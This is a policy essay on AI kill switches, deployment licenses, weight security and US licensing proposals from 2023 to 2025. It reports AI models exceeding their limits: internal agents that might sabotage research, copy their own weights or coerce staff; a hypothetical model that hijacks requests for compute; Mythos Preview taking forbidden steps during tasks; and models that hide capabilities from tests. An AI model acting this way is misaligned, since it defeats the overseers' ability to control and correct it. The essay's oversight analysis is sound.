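# Kill switches and deployment licenses for AI, and their limits once model weights exist

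## How a model is run, and what a license or a kill switch can reach

A kill switch is a technical means of stopping a model from running or cutting off people's access to it. A deployment license is official permission that a developer must obtain before offering a model to anyone outside the company. Since 2023, legislators in the US Congress and in California have proposed one or the other, mostly for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. A license acts before release and a kill switch after it, but both apply to the service through which a developer gives people access. The model itself is a long list of numbers, and how much either control can do depends on who has that list and how many machines it is on.

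The numbers are the model's weights. *What are Weights?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, defines them as the numerical parameters that set the strength of the connections between artificial neurons. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of examples, the adjustments stop and the values stay fixed. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, sometimes trillions. Everything the model can do comes from these values and a comparatively small program that multiplies them in the right order.

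### From a request to the weights and back

Inference means running a trained model. A person types a question into a chat page, or a company's software sends one through an API (an interface for programs), and the request carries an account's credentials. The developer's systems check that the account is not suspended and has not used up its quota, and many also run the text through a filter. A routing program then picks a server whose chips already hold the weights in memory. The chips convert the text to numbers and use the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, often hundreds of times for a single answer. The finished text goes back to the user, sometimes through another filter. This process does not change the weights, and the user never receives them.

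A developer can stop the service by closing the account, shutting down the interface or removing the weights from the servers' memory. All three leave the stored weights file intact.

Users can often reach the same model by more than one route. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), an engineering account by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes models too large for a single chip, which the company splits across tens of chips or more. Users reached them through Anthropic's own API, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began to send some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and had it running on its own platforms and on Vertex by September 16. The rollout to Bedrock was still unfinished when the company published its account. The episode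 is evidence that a developer's decision does not take effect everywhere at once, although an emergency stop could presumably be deployed faster than a bug fix.

Stopping a model is slower on Bedrock because the developer needs Amazon to act. According to *Data protection*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, Amazon copies a model provider's software into accounts that Amazon's own team owns and operates. The provider cannot access those accounts, the logs or the customers' prompts, so it cannot watch for misuse there by itself.

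Some copies are even further away. The US agency in charge of nuclear weapons announced that the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory was running OpenAI's reasoning models on a classified network (NNSA, 2025). Vox later reported, as quoted by van der Weij on the forum LessWrong, that an OpenAI representative with an armed escort had carried the weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases. A command issued on OpenAI's own servers would not affect that copy, so the laboratory would have to turn it off.

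### Five stages in the life of a model

Training a frontier model occupies a large cluster of chips for months. A deployment license does not apply during this stage because nobody outside the developer can use the model yet. A kill switch built to stop inference does not stop training, but anyone in charge of the cluster can halt the run. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, so a halted run usually leaves a working but weaker model.

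*Finished weights.* When training ends, the capability exists as a file in storage. Neither a deployment license nor a kill switch applies to a stored file. Security matters at this stage because anyone who copies the file gets the product of the whole effort. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND, describes the weights as a developer's "crown jewels", which a thief could exploit directly.

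*Internal use.* The developer's staff now run the model to write code, do research and test it. Inference is under way, so a switch could physically interrupt it. Whether a law can order that, and whether a license covers internal use, depends on how the law is written. If "deployment" means making a model available to outsiders, a company can use an unlicensed model internally indefinitely. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, found that most of the definitions of "deploy" it examined could extend beyond public or commercial release, and that some expressly covered internal use. It also found that governance of such use was apparently absent. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) still described outside oversight as limited, while developers were increasingly using their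 best models internally to automate AI research. It points to periodic reporting under emerging rules, including California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. A regulator may therefore learn about a model at this stage without having any say over whether it runs.

Licenses and kill switches both have their full effect on a hosted release. Without a license, the developer may not open the interface to outsiders. Once it is open, a kill switch can disable accounts, features or servers. The weights stay on machines that the developer controls or rents, though Bedrock and Los Alamos are more complicated cases.

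Some developers post their weights for anyone to download. A license can matter a great deal just before publication, because an official could refuse permission. Afterwards the developer can take down the download page and stop hosting the model, but it has no connection to the copies on other people's machines. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) exclude open models from *Deployment corrections*, their framework for responding to incidents with frontier models, for this reason, and call the restrictions they discuss "largely unenforceable" for such models.

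O'Brien and colleagues see cloud companies as one partial remedy. Large models need a lot of memory and many chips, and most large-scale deployment happens in data centers that cloud companies own. A cloud company can see which customers rent thousands of chips, help trace a harmful deployment to whoever launched it, and shut it off. This would catch a big commercial service running on stolen or published weights, but it would do much less about a group with its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that even a rule requiring users to register models for large-scale inference might be hard to verify and enforce.

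A model need not pass through all five stages. Many stop at hosted release, and thieves can obtain finished weights before anyone has applied for a license.

### The ladder of deployment corrections

O'Brien and colleagues use the term "deployment corrections" for the smaller steps between leaving a model alone and shutting it down. They took the idea from incident response in cybersecurity, and they sort the steps into restrictions on users, frequency of access, capabilities or features, and kinds of use, with shutdown as the last resort. Graded steps matter mostly because a company whose only tool is an off switch will be reluctant to use it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, when hardly anyone depended on either. A company whose model runs inside thousands of other products, some of them in hospitals or power grids,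 will hesitate far longer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) now includes the graded approach.

**Throttling** caps prompts per hour, calls to outside software, or the number of users or applications. It helps when harm depends on volume, but not when a single answer is enough, such as the design of a pathogen. In one of the framework's hypothetical scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit, users discover that autonomous agents have become practical, and someone uses many of them to attack a small country's government. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers.

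**Disabling a feature** can mean cutting the model off from web browsing and other tools, reducing how much text it can take in, ending customers' ability to train it further, or filtering its outputs for malware and viral genomes. Filtering leaves the model's underlying abilities in the weights, and retraining it to refuse may leave them there too. O'Brien and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method, steers a model away from dangerous outputs but does not directly remove the capability behind them. Skilled users sometimes find a way around a filter, and anyone with the weights can run the model without one.

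**Suspending accounts** cuts off individuals or groups by identity or internet address. OpenAI blocked all of Italy this way in 2023. An allowlist does the reverse, keeping only a few trusted customers connected. Suspension depends on identifying users, so it works poorly against people who use the model inside another company's app. It also can't take back what a user already has. If a dangerous design is in circulation, closing the account that requested it only stops that account from requesting another.

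**Returning to an earlier version** replaces the new model with its predecessor. Customers keep a service, though some of their software may break, for example if the older model accepts only shorter texts. The newer weights remain in storage, available for reuse or internal work. This step also assumes that the older model doesn't have the same fault. In another of the framework's scenarios, a model hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power, and the developer declines to bring back any earlier model until it has been tested for the same behavior. Returning to an earlier model differs from an ordinary engineering rollback, such as Anthropic's in September 2025, which reversed changes to the software around the models and kept the same models in service.

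Most people take "kill switch" to mean **stopping inference**. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between removing a model from the market and powering off the part of the data center where it runs. Market removal ends outside access but can leave the developer's own staff using the model as before. Powering off stops everything on those machines, including internal work. Neither affects machines elsewhere, and both leave the weights on disk, so an operator can load them again.

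How quickly a model can be shut down depends on who is allowed to give the order. In the fictional hijacking scenario, an automatic rule disconnects most customers once more than 3% of responses draw complaints. By five in the morning, the security team has worked out that this is a hack. The chief executive is asleep, and the team's lead orders a full shutdown under a plan written in advance. The scenario shows why the framework devotes so many pages to thresholds and lines of authority, since the technical ability to shut a model down is of little use if nobody on duty is allowed to use it.

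**Deleting the weights** is the only correction that removes the capability, and it works only if every copy is deleted, including backups, versions saved during training, copies at cloud partners, and derivatives (models made by modifying the original). Showing that no copy survives is much harder than showing that a server is off. Deletion also leaves intact the knowledge of how to build the model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that this knowledge is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and is far harder to contain than weights. They also report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that deleted a model and changed its mind two years later would need about an eighth of the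 original computation to train one that performs as well. Deletion also destroys evidence that investigators could use. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require a developer under an emergency order to preserve the weights.

### License, notice, audit and recall

All of these corrections come after release. With a license, the developer may not proceed until an official agrees. The official can attach conditions, which could include a working kill switch. US nuclear regulation, which O'Brien and colleagues cite as a precedent, similarly requires applicants for an operating license to include plans for coping with emergencies.

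A notice duty requires a developer to tell the authorities something, either before a release or after an accident, but not to wait for an answer. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, for instance, a company would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. A report doesn't stop anything by itself, but it may give an official grounds to act.

An audit is an outside check on whether the developer's account is accurate. It can precede a license, or follow a shutdown order to confirm that the company complied. Unless a rule attaches consequences to a bad result, the auditor can do little more than publish it.

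A recall withdraws a product that customers already have. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Senator Richard Blumenthal discussed how to recall dangerous models. The term comes from physical goods and fits AI awkwardly. A hosted model is easier to recall than a car because customers only ever had access to it. Recalling published weights amounts to asking strangers to delete their copies.

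The framework's list of shutdown measures includes a moratorium, under which a withdrawn model may not return until an independent reviewer approves. This is effectively a license requirement, but it applies only to models that have already caused trouble.

A license also becomes outdated, because the official relies on tests done at one time while users keep finding ways to get more out of the same weights, by connecting them to tools or arranging them into agents. O'Brien and colleagues give this as a main reason for needing corrections. A regime would need a kill switch to respond to such discoveries, and licenses to act before the first incident.

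### Copying a terabyte

It can take only minutes to copy a model's weights off the machines where these controls apply. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A network link that carries 10 gigabits (10¹⁰ bits) per second can transfer that in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes.

Models of this size exist. *Kimi-K2*, a family of open-weight models that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has a trillion parameters. The company's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion, which would take about 37 minutes to transfer at one byte each. Using two bytes per parameter would double the time, and using half a byte would halve it. Real links rarely run at full speed, but the transfer still would not take months.

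Training takes months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, an analysis by a research group that tracks AI's inputs, found that training runs had been lengthening by a factor of about 1.4 each year and would on that trend last a year around 2029, with a wide range of uncertainty. At that rate, a run in 2026 would take four to five months, more than ten thousand times as long as the copy. According to 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*, a series of mathematical explainers, the arithmetic needed to train the largest language models would take well over 100 million years at a billion additions and multiplications per second.

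Developing a model also costs far more than storing a copy of it. A chart in *The price of the frontier*, by the commentator Poleg, uses Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final runs behind its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Anyone with a copy of the weights gets the benefit of all that spending, and the copy fits on a single consumer disk. The argument that control at deployment comes too late starts from this disproportion.

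Someone who copies a trillion-parameter model still needs expensive chips to run it, though far fewer than its developer needed to train it. Those chips are on sale. The Kimi K3 page on Dell's model hub lists a standard Dell server with Nvidia chips as a compatible platform. The 13-minute copying time assumes an open 10-gigabit-per-second connection out of the building. If a developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that store its weights to 10 megabits per second, copying the same terabyte takes more than nine days, long enough for a security team to notice. This limit protects only the weights on the developer's own machines, not copies it has already published or given to a partner.

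## The argument that control at deployment comes too late

A developer can have a finished model for months before offering it to anyone, and copies of the weights can outlast any decision to withdraw it. The main objection to relying on licenses and kill switches starts from those two facts. Written out as premises and a conclusion, it goes like this:

1. Training puts a model's capabilities, including dangerous ones, into its weights before anyone outside the company can use them.
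2. Whoever has a copy of the weights and enough computing power can use those capabilities.
3. A deployment license settles only whether the developer may offer the model to outsiders. A kill switch works only on machines that its operator controls.
4. Serious harm can come about before either control applies, or on machines that neither one reaches, or because nobody is willing to use the controls on a finished product.
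5. So a government that relies on these two controls alone will fail to prevent some serious harms. To prevent them it has to act earlier, on security, internal use or training.

The fourth premise contains three claims that need different evidence. *Early harm* is the claim that a model can cause damage before release, through thieves, insiders, the developer's own use or the model's own actions. *No recall* is the claim that nobody can get copies back once they are on other people's machines. *Release pressure* is the claim that once a model is finished and its cost already paid, executives and officials will find it hard to resist releasing it. The first two claims concern what the controls can physically do, while release pressure concerns whether anyone will use them, so it could be true even if the license and the switch worked perfectly.

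### Harm before release

In January 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, published the essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The essay criticizes the field's focus on testing models before their public release, which was the focus of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety policies and of METR's own earlier work.

That schedule makes sense for ordinary products. Before selling their products, carmakers run crash tests, toy makers check for choking hazards and medical device makers run clinical trials. Most of the risk falls on buyers, who aren't exposed to it until the sale, so testing before then is early enough. But a company can endanger the public merely by possessing a powerful AI model or using it internally. METR accepts that testing before deployment would suit AI if most of the danger came from malicious users or mass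 adoption, but it prefers to compare AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strong security long before deployment.

METR describes three ways this could happen. Outsiders could steal the weights, or the algorithmic secrets they need to build a similar model. Employees could secretly misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. AI agents working inside the company could pursue goals nobody gave them, by sabotaging research, copying their own weights to outside machines, or persuading or coercing people to support them. METR thinks agents could do this even during training.

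According to a footnote in the essay, taking a model off a public interface ends the risk from outside users, and stopping internal use ends the risk from internal use, but stopping training does not end the risk of theft because the weights already exist. METR concludes that training is much less reversible than deployment, contrary to the usual intuition that release is the point of no return. This holds only for hosted models, since published weights cannot be recalled. METR also limits its claim that possessing the weights is dangerous to cases "absent strong security measures". If a developer could make theft practically impossible, a finished model in storage would be about as dangerous as the toy in the warehouse.

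METR also objects to secrecy. A company that announces its models only on release exposes people to risks they didn't agree to and that no one outside the company can check. People also lose the chance to prepare. If they know that a company has a model that makes photorealistic pictures of any scene, for example, they can be suitably suspicious of pictures.

According to METR, developers should forecast a model's capabilities before training it and avoid building one that their safeguards cannot handle. They should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, secure existing weights before developing stronger models, monitor their own staff and agents, and disclose dangerous capabilities even in models they have not released. METR would also keep testing before release, which it considers probably necessary but not sufficient.

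METR wrote about testing, not licenses or kill switches. Its criticism also applies to licenses, because officials would be relying on the same tests at the same late stage. It applies only partly to kill switches, because a switch that covers the developer's own servers could stop a misbehaving agent inside the company if somebody noticed the misbehavior.

The evidence for these dangers is uneven. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is limited comfort, since a competent spy agency would try to leave no trace. They also cite research indicating that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and they expect some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply chain, to take years.

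Charnock and colleagues describe how a model used internally could cause damage that outlasts it. A compromised or misaligned model that does AI research could put exploitable flaws into code or poison the training data of its successors, and turning it off later would leave the flaws in place. This scenario is hypothetical, but models have already caused harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

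### Copies that nobody can get back

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a model's risks spread internationally and irreversibly once its weights are out, and its safeguards are relatively easy to remove. Few people dispute this, and later cases of published and leaked weights support it. When weights are stolen, the inability to recall them is an objection to both kill switches and licenses. When the developer publishes them, it is a much stronger objection to kill switches than to licenses, because an official could have refused permission.

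Wrongly agreeing is the more serious mistake, however, because the official can reverse a refusal next month but can't reverse an agreement. The official therefore has reason to demand strong evidence before agreeing, but such evidence is hard to get. Bengio and colleagues discuss one common test, "marginal risk", meaning how much a release adds to the danger from existing models and other technologies. Marginal risk is difficult to estimate. Even when the estimates are right, a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the one before, can pass every time and still add up to a large increase in danger.

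### Pressure to release a finished model

Release pressure has the least direct evidence behind it, but an example shows how it could work. Suppose a training run costs $500 million and the developer expects to earn $900 million from releasing the model, after the cost of running it. Tests on the finished model then reveal a risk of expensive accidents, which lowers the expected earnings to $400 million. Had the developer known this at the start, it would not have trained the model, because it would have expected to lose $100 million. But the $500 million is already spent, so the developer still has a financial reason to release the model, since it expects to earn $400 million more than by shelving it.

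The developer's accounts are correct, but they may leave out harm to other people, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an ordinary market failure. They add that a company risks losing customers to less cautious competitors if it delays a release for more testing. Governments face a similar choice when they treat AI as a strategic asset and suspect that other countries are not slowing down. A licensing official would work for one of those governments, and denying a license would mean blocking a product that already exists, that customers are waiting for and that a foreign rival may soon match.

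### The case for rules before development

*Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article by David Janků for the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), goes further than METR. Janků wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build, require safety guarantees before development begins, and cooperate internationally so that companies have less reason to cut corners. US legislators have since also proposed acting earlier, for example in the Sanders–Casar pause bill.

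Several of Janků's reasons concern the weakness of tests. Users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its launch, despite thorough testing. Further training can remove a model's safeguards for as little as $200. A sufficiently advanced model might recognize a test and hide what it can do. If future agents keep learning while in use, they will change after they pass their tests.

He also points to models that a deployment license would miss entirely. Developers sometimes build a dangerous model on purpose to study how to make others safer, much as virologists do in gain-of-function research. They don't intend to release it, so they would never apply for a license, but somebody could still steal it or release it by accident.

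His examples of competitive pressure come from other industries. Before a fatal crash in 2018, Uber's engineers had disabled an emergency brake on a self-driving car because they worried that it would make the car look overcautious beside its competitors. The case shows people weakening a safeguard under pressure, but it is poor evidence that rules before development would have helped, since a rule about brakes on test cars would have been enough.

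If dangers are so hard to find that testers miss them in a finished model, a regulator will have even more trouble finding them in a plan for one, which complicates this case for early rules. Janků's proposal partly avoids the problem because it would restrict whole kinds of system, such as agents that plan over long periods, and so does not depend on measuring a particular model. But it would also stop harmless systems of the same kind, and nobody would find out that they were harmless.

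### Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

An AI model can exist for months before any model of its class is generally available, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on February 24, 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). On April 7, *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the model publicly and limited access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system, and did not plan to make it generally available. By June 2, Anthropic was widening access to around 200 organizations, 9to5Mac (2026) reported. On June 9, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use.

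The announcement came 42 days after the first internal use, and general release came 63 days after that. Fable 5 was a new model, so the 105 days measure how long this level of capability existed inside one company before the public could use it. A license for general release would have had no effect during that time. A license for any outside access would have applied within a few weeks of the first internal use, because many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by April 7.

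Anthropic was worried enough by signs during training that it held the model back for a 24-hour review, the first time it had done so before internal use. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Staff then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions, in which the model took reckless or forbidden steps to finish a task. Anthropic believes the model was using unacceptable means to do what users had asked, not pursuing a hidden goal. It also admits that it did not know how risky the model was when it first gave staff access, and that the review had missed the most concerning behavior. This is good evidence that a developer can misjudge a model it is already using, but much weaker evidence of catastrophe before release, since Anthropic considered the risk manageable throughout.

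Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos, a restricted release, on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. One of them worked for a contractor, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had no indication that its own systems were affected, and the group was reportedly not using the model for hacking, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted. Nobody reported that weights had left the company. The group was using a hosted model, so Anthropic could cut off access once it knew, but they had two weeks of access before the news came out.

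Withholding a uniquely powerful model may even make theft more likely, because people who cannot buy access to it have more reason to steal it. The newsletter Platformer judged in *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that the incentive to steal Anthropic's weights had just gone up significantly.

The June release is less clear evidence of pressure to release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stressed how quickly the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. Anthropic attributed the change to better safeguards. Separate AI systems now detected requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, and passed them to an older model. A public bounty program produced no general method of defeating the safeguards in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though the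 UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one. Anthropic also wrote that it wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards blocked too much. The dates are consistent with both better safeguards and pressure to release. Anthropic held back a finished and expensive model for months in a competitive market, which counts against the strongest form of release pressure. But it was not forgoing all the revenue, because it planned to charge partners once they had used up their free credits.

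### How far the replies go

Defenders of deployment control can argue that access to a hosted model can be revoked. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12, within three days of its launch, under a US government order. For hosted models, this fully answers the objection that a model cannot be recalled after release. It also partly answers the concern about pressure to release, since a mistaken permission can be reversed, although Bengio and colleagues warn that fixing problems after deployment disrupts the many services that depend on the model. Revoking access does not prevent harm from weights stolen before deployment.

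A second reply is that misusing stolen weights on a large scale requires people who can run the model and enough chips to run many copies at once. A hosted release gives access to millions of people who have neither, so a license that governs it covers the easiest route to mass misuse. This limits two of the argument's concerns, that copied weights can't be recalled and that theft can cause harm before deployment, to groups with money and hardware. But the thieves most able to defeat a developer's security are states, which have both. The reply also fails for internal use, because a model inside the company already runs next to some of the largest collections of chips in the world.

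Evidence improves after release, too. Millions of users try things that no tester thought of, and Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which can entrench useless rules by acting too early or leave society exposed by waiting. This is an objection to rules before development, but it does not refute any of the three claims about deployment control. Better evidence after release is of little use if the weights are already public. Developers can also get such evidence before release, as Anthropic did when it learned about Mythos Preview's worst behavior from monitored use by its own staff.

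Capability is also hard to predict before training. Mythos Preview improved on its predecessors by more than the earlier trend in Anthropic's models, so a regulator who had extended that trend would have underestimated it. Bengio and colleagues note a related weakness in rules that apply above a set amount of training computation, which is that developers can now make a model more capable by using more computation each time it answers. Again, this is a reason to doubt strict rules before training, but it doesn't show that control at deployment comes early enough. It is a weaker objection to METR's proposals, which add tests during development and before wide internal use. Anthropic did see early signs of Mythos Preview's capability during training, and acted on them.

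The best answer to release pressure is that a license can influence decisions long before anyone applies for it. A developer might expect to earn $900 million from releasing a model that costs $500 million to train. If it thinks an official will refuse permission with probability *p*, its expected earnings are (1 − *p*) × $900 million, and training stops being worthwhile once *p* passes about 44%. Control at deployment then also controls training. The effect weakens as models become more useful inside the company, because the developer keeps that value even if the license is refused. If internal use is worth another $300 million, the chance of refusal has to exceed about 78% before the developer gives up the project.

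### When deployment control would be enough

A license and a kill switch would be enough on their own only if the weights were safe from theft, even by states, from the moment the first useful copy was saved during training. The evidence that Bengio and colleagues collected indicates that the weights are not that secure, and neither control can make them so.

For control at deployment to come early enough, internal use would have to be harmless, or the law would have to count it as deployment and someone would have to monitor it properly. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses. They also note that California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Mythos Preview went from first internal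 use to outside partners in less than half a quarter, so a regulator could have read about the internal stage after it was over.

Officials would need tests good enough to judge open weights before publication, and they would have to be willing to refuse a finished model. They could tolerate more mistakes with hosted models, as long as the harm built up slowly and someone noticed it in time to stop it. That might be true of a flood of fraudulent messages, but not of a single answer that helps someone make a pathogen.

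## The Hawley–Blumenthal licensing proposals, 2023 to 2025

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. According to the transcript, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman suggested that the government consider licensing and testing for both the development and the release of models above some threshold of capability, which goes further than a deployment license alone.

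Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific rules. Altman wanted a new agency that could grant and revoke licenses, tests that models must pass before deployment (for example, whether a model can copy itself onto outside machines), and independent auditors to check the results. Asked which models should need a license, he said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power used in training, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He would have preferred a threshold based on a list of dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Under his proposal, startups and open-source developers would face lighter rules.

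Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear reactors, which nobody may build without a license. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, preferred to compare it to drugs. Under his proposal, a developer would have to persuade outside scientists that a model's benefits outweighed its harms before offering it to 100 million people, and an agency would monitor the model after release and could recall it. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted existing agencies to regulate particular uses of AI instead, although she conceded that some tools might need a license.

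Hawley doubted that an agency would work. He said agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they are supposed to watch, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal warned that the companies would outmaneuver a regulator that lacked money and scientific expertise.

Altman also mentioned that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before deploying it. He offered this as evidence of caution, and it is, but it also means that the company had a finished frontier model for half a year before a deployment license would have had any effect.

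Blumenthal and Hawley announced a joint framework for legislation on September 8, 2023. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The framework, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policy documents as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), is only five paragraphs long. It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a license, they would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing their data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants. The framework also included strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, which addressed Hawley's worry about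 regulatory capture, and a private right to sue, which he had also wanted.

The framework left out most of the details that determine how early a license would apply. It covered companies "developing" models but did not specify whether they would need the license before training or only before release. It also did not specify what would happen if a model did badly in its tests, or when the licensing body could revoke a license. It proposed export controls on advanced models but no security standard for weights.

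### How a license would work

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper from the same summer, addresses some of these gaps. It describes licensing as the strictest of several ways to make developers follow safety standards. Some of its 24 contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

The developer applies for a license. A government could license the activity, requiring separate permission for each new model, or license the company, which could then release several models under one license. The applicant shows that it has met a set of standards by testing the model for dangerous capabilities and for how well people can control it, and by having outside experts examine it. A standard protocol then links the assessed risk to a decision to release the model freely, release it with safeguards, or not release it.

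A supervisory authority makes the decision, though Anderljung and colleagues do not say which agency should do this. The company keeps its license only while it meets the standards, which include monitoring the model in use and repeating the risk assessment when somebody discovers a new capability. If the company breaks the rules, the authority can publicize the breach, impose a fine or, in serious cases, revoke the license, as financial regulators can do with banks. Revoking a license would shut down a hosted service but would not recall published weights.

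Anderljung and colleagues thought that a deployment license might be inadequate for models capable of large-scale harm, because models could be stolen or used internally before release, and companies may never release some of them. So they suggested a second license, for development, which could require good security against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. There are precedents in the United States. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections, whether or not they intend to sell anything.

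The paper reserves licensing for the highest-risk activities. It warns that licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023 and that regulation can strengthen the companies already in the lead.

### Why a model is harder to license than a drug

Marcus's comparison with drugs has been examined the most carefully. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what makes approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) work and whether frontier AI has the same features. It defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, in which the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The veto gives companies a reason to test thoroughly. A drug company also earns most from its newest products, so it wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next one.

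For this to work, the regulator has to know what the product is. A drug is a particular molecule, and data from thousands of patients who took it can be pooled. A model changes when a customer trains it further or connects it to new tools, and it is unclear how much change makes it a new product that needs a new approval.

The regulator also has to know what to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate its probability, but nobody has comparable statistics for AI catastrophes. Testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses tend to try scenarios they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

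The difference between drugs and AI models that matters most for the timing of control is the risk from products that never reach the market. There is little risk that someone will seize a failed drug and put it to another use, but an unreleased model can be stolen. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs, or even for operating the data centers where regulated models are trained and stored.

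Drug regulation also has problems after approval. One study found that five years after drugs were approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study them further. An AI license that depends on monitoring after release would need better enforcement.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. American drug regulation began in 1906 with the power to remove products already on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof that a drug works was not required until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could use lighter rules on registration and reporting to learn what a later approval system would need, but they admit that gradual learning is a poor plan if the first serious accident is a catastrophe.

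### The Senate bills of 2024 and 2025

The next Senate proposal was the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, introduced in December 2024 by Mitt Romney, a Republican from Utah, and colleagues from both parties. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before deployment and assess whether they could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. The bill lapsed within weeks, when that Congress ended.

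Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the U.S. Senate on September 29, 2025. The bill is much narrower than their 2023 framework. It would require developers to take part in a new testing program at the Department of Energy, but it does not include a licensing requirement or an independent oversight body.

The bill would cover any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution of Congress approving it became law. This process is slow for a threshold that becomes outdated quickly. If the computing power needed for a given performance kept halving about every eight months, as it did until 2023, then by the end of the program's seven years a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with fewer than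 10²³ operations, far below the threshold.

Participation is required of every covered developer, meaning anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for interstate or foreign commerce. This includes anyone preparing to start a training run, so the duty could begin before the model exists. "Substantially modifies" might also cover a small company that further trains somebody else's very large model.

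The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the testing program. It would offer standardized, classified tests, including attacks by testers as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies, and give each participant a formal report on the risks it found. The department would use the tests to estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include use by terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, attempts by a model to deceive its operators, and loss of control.

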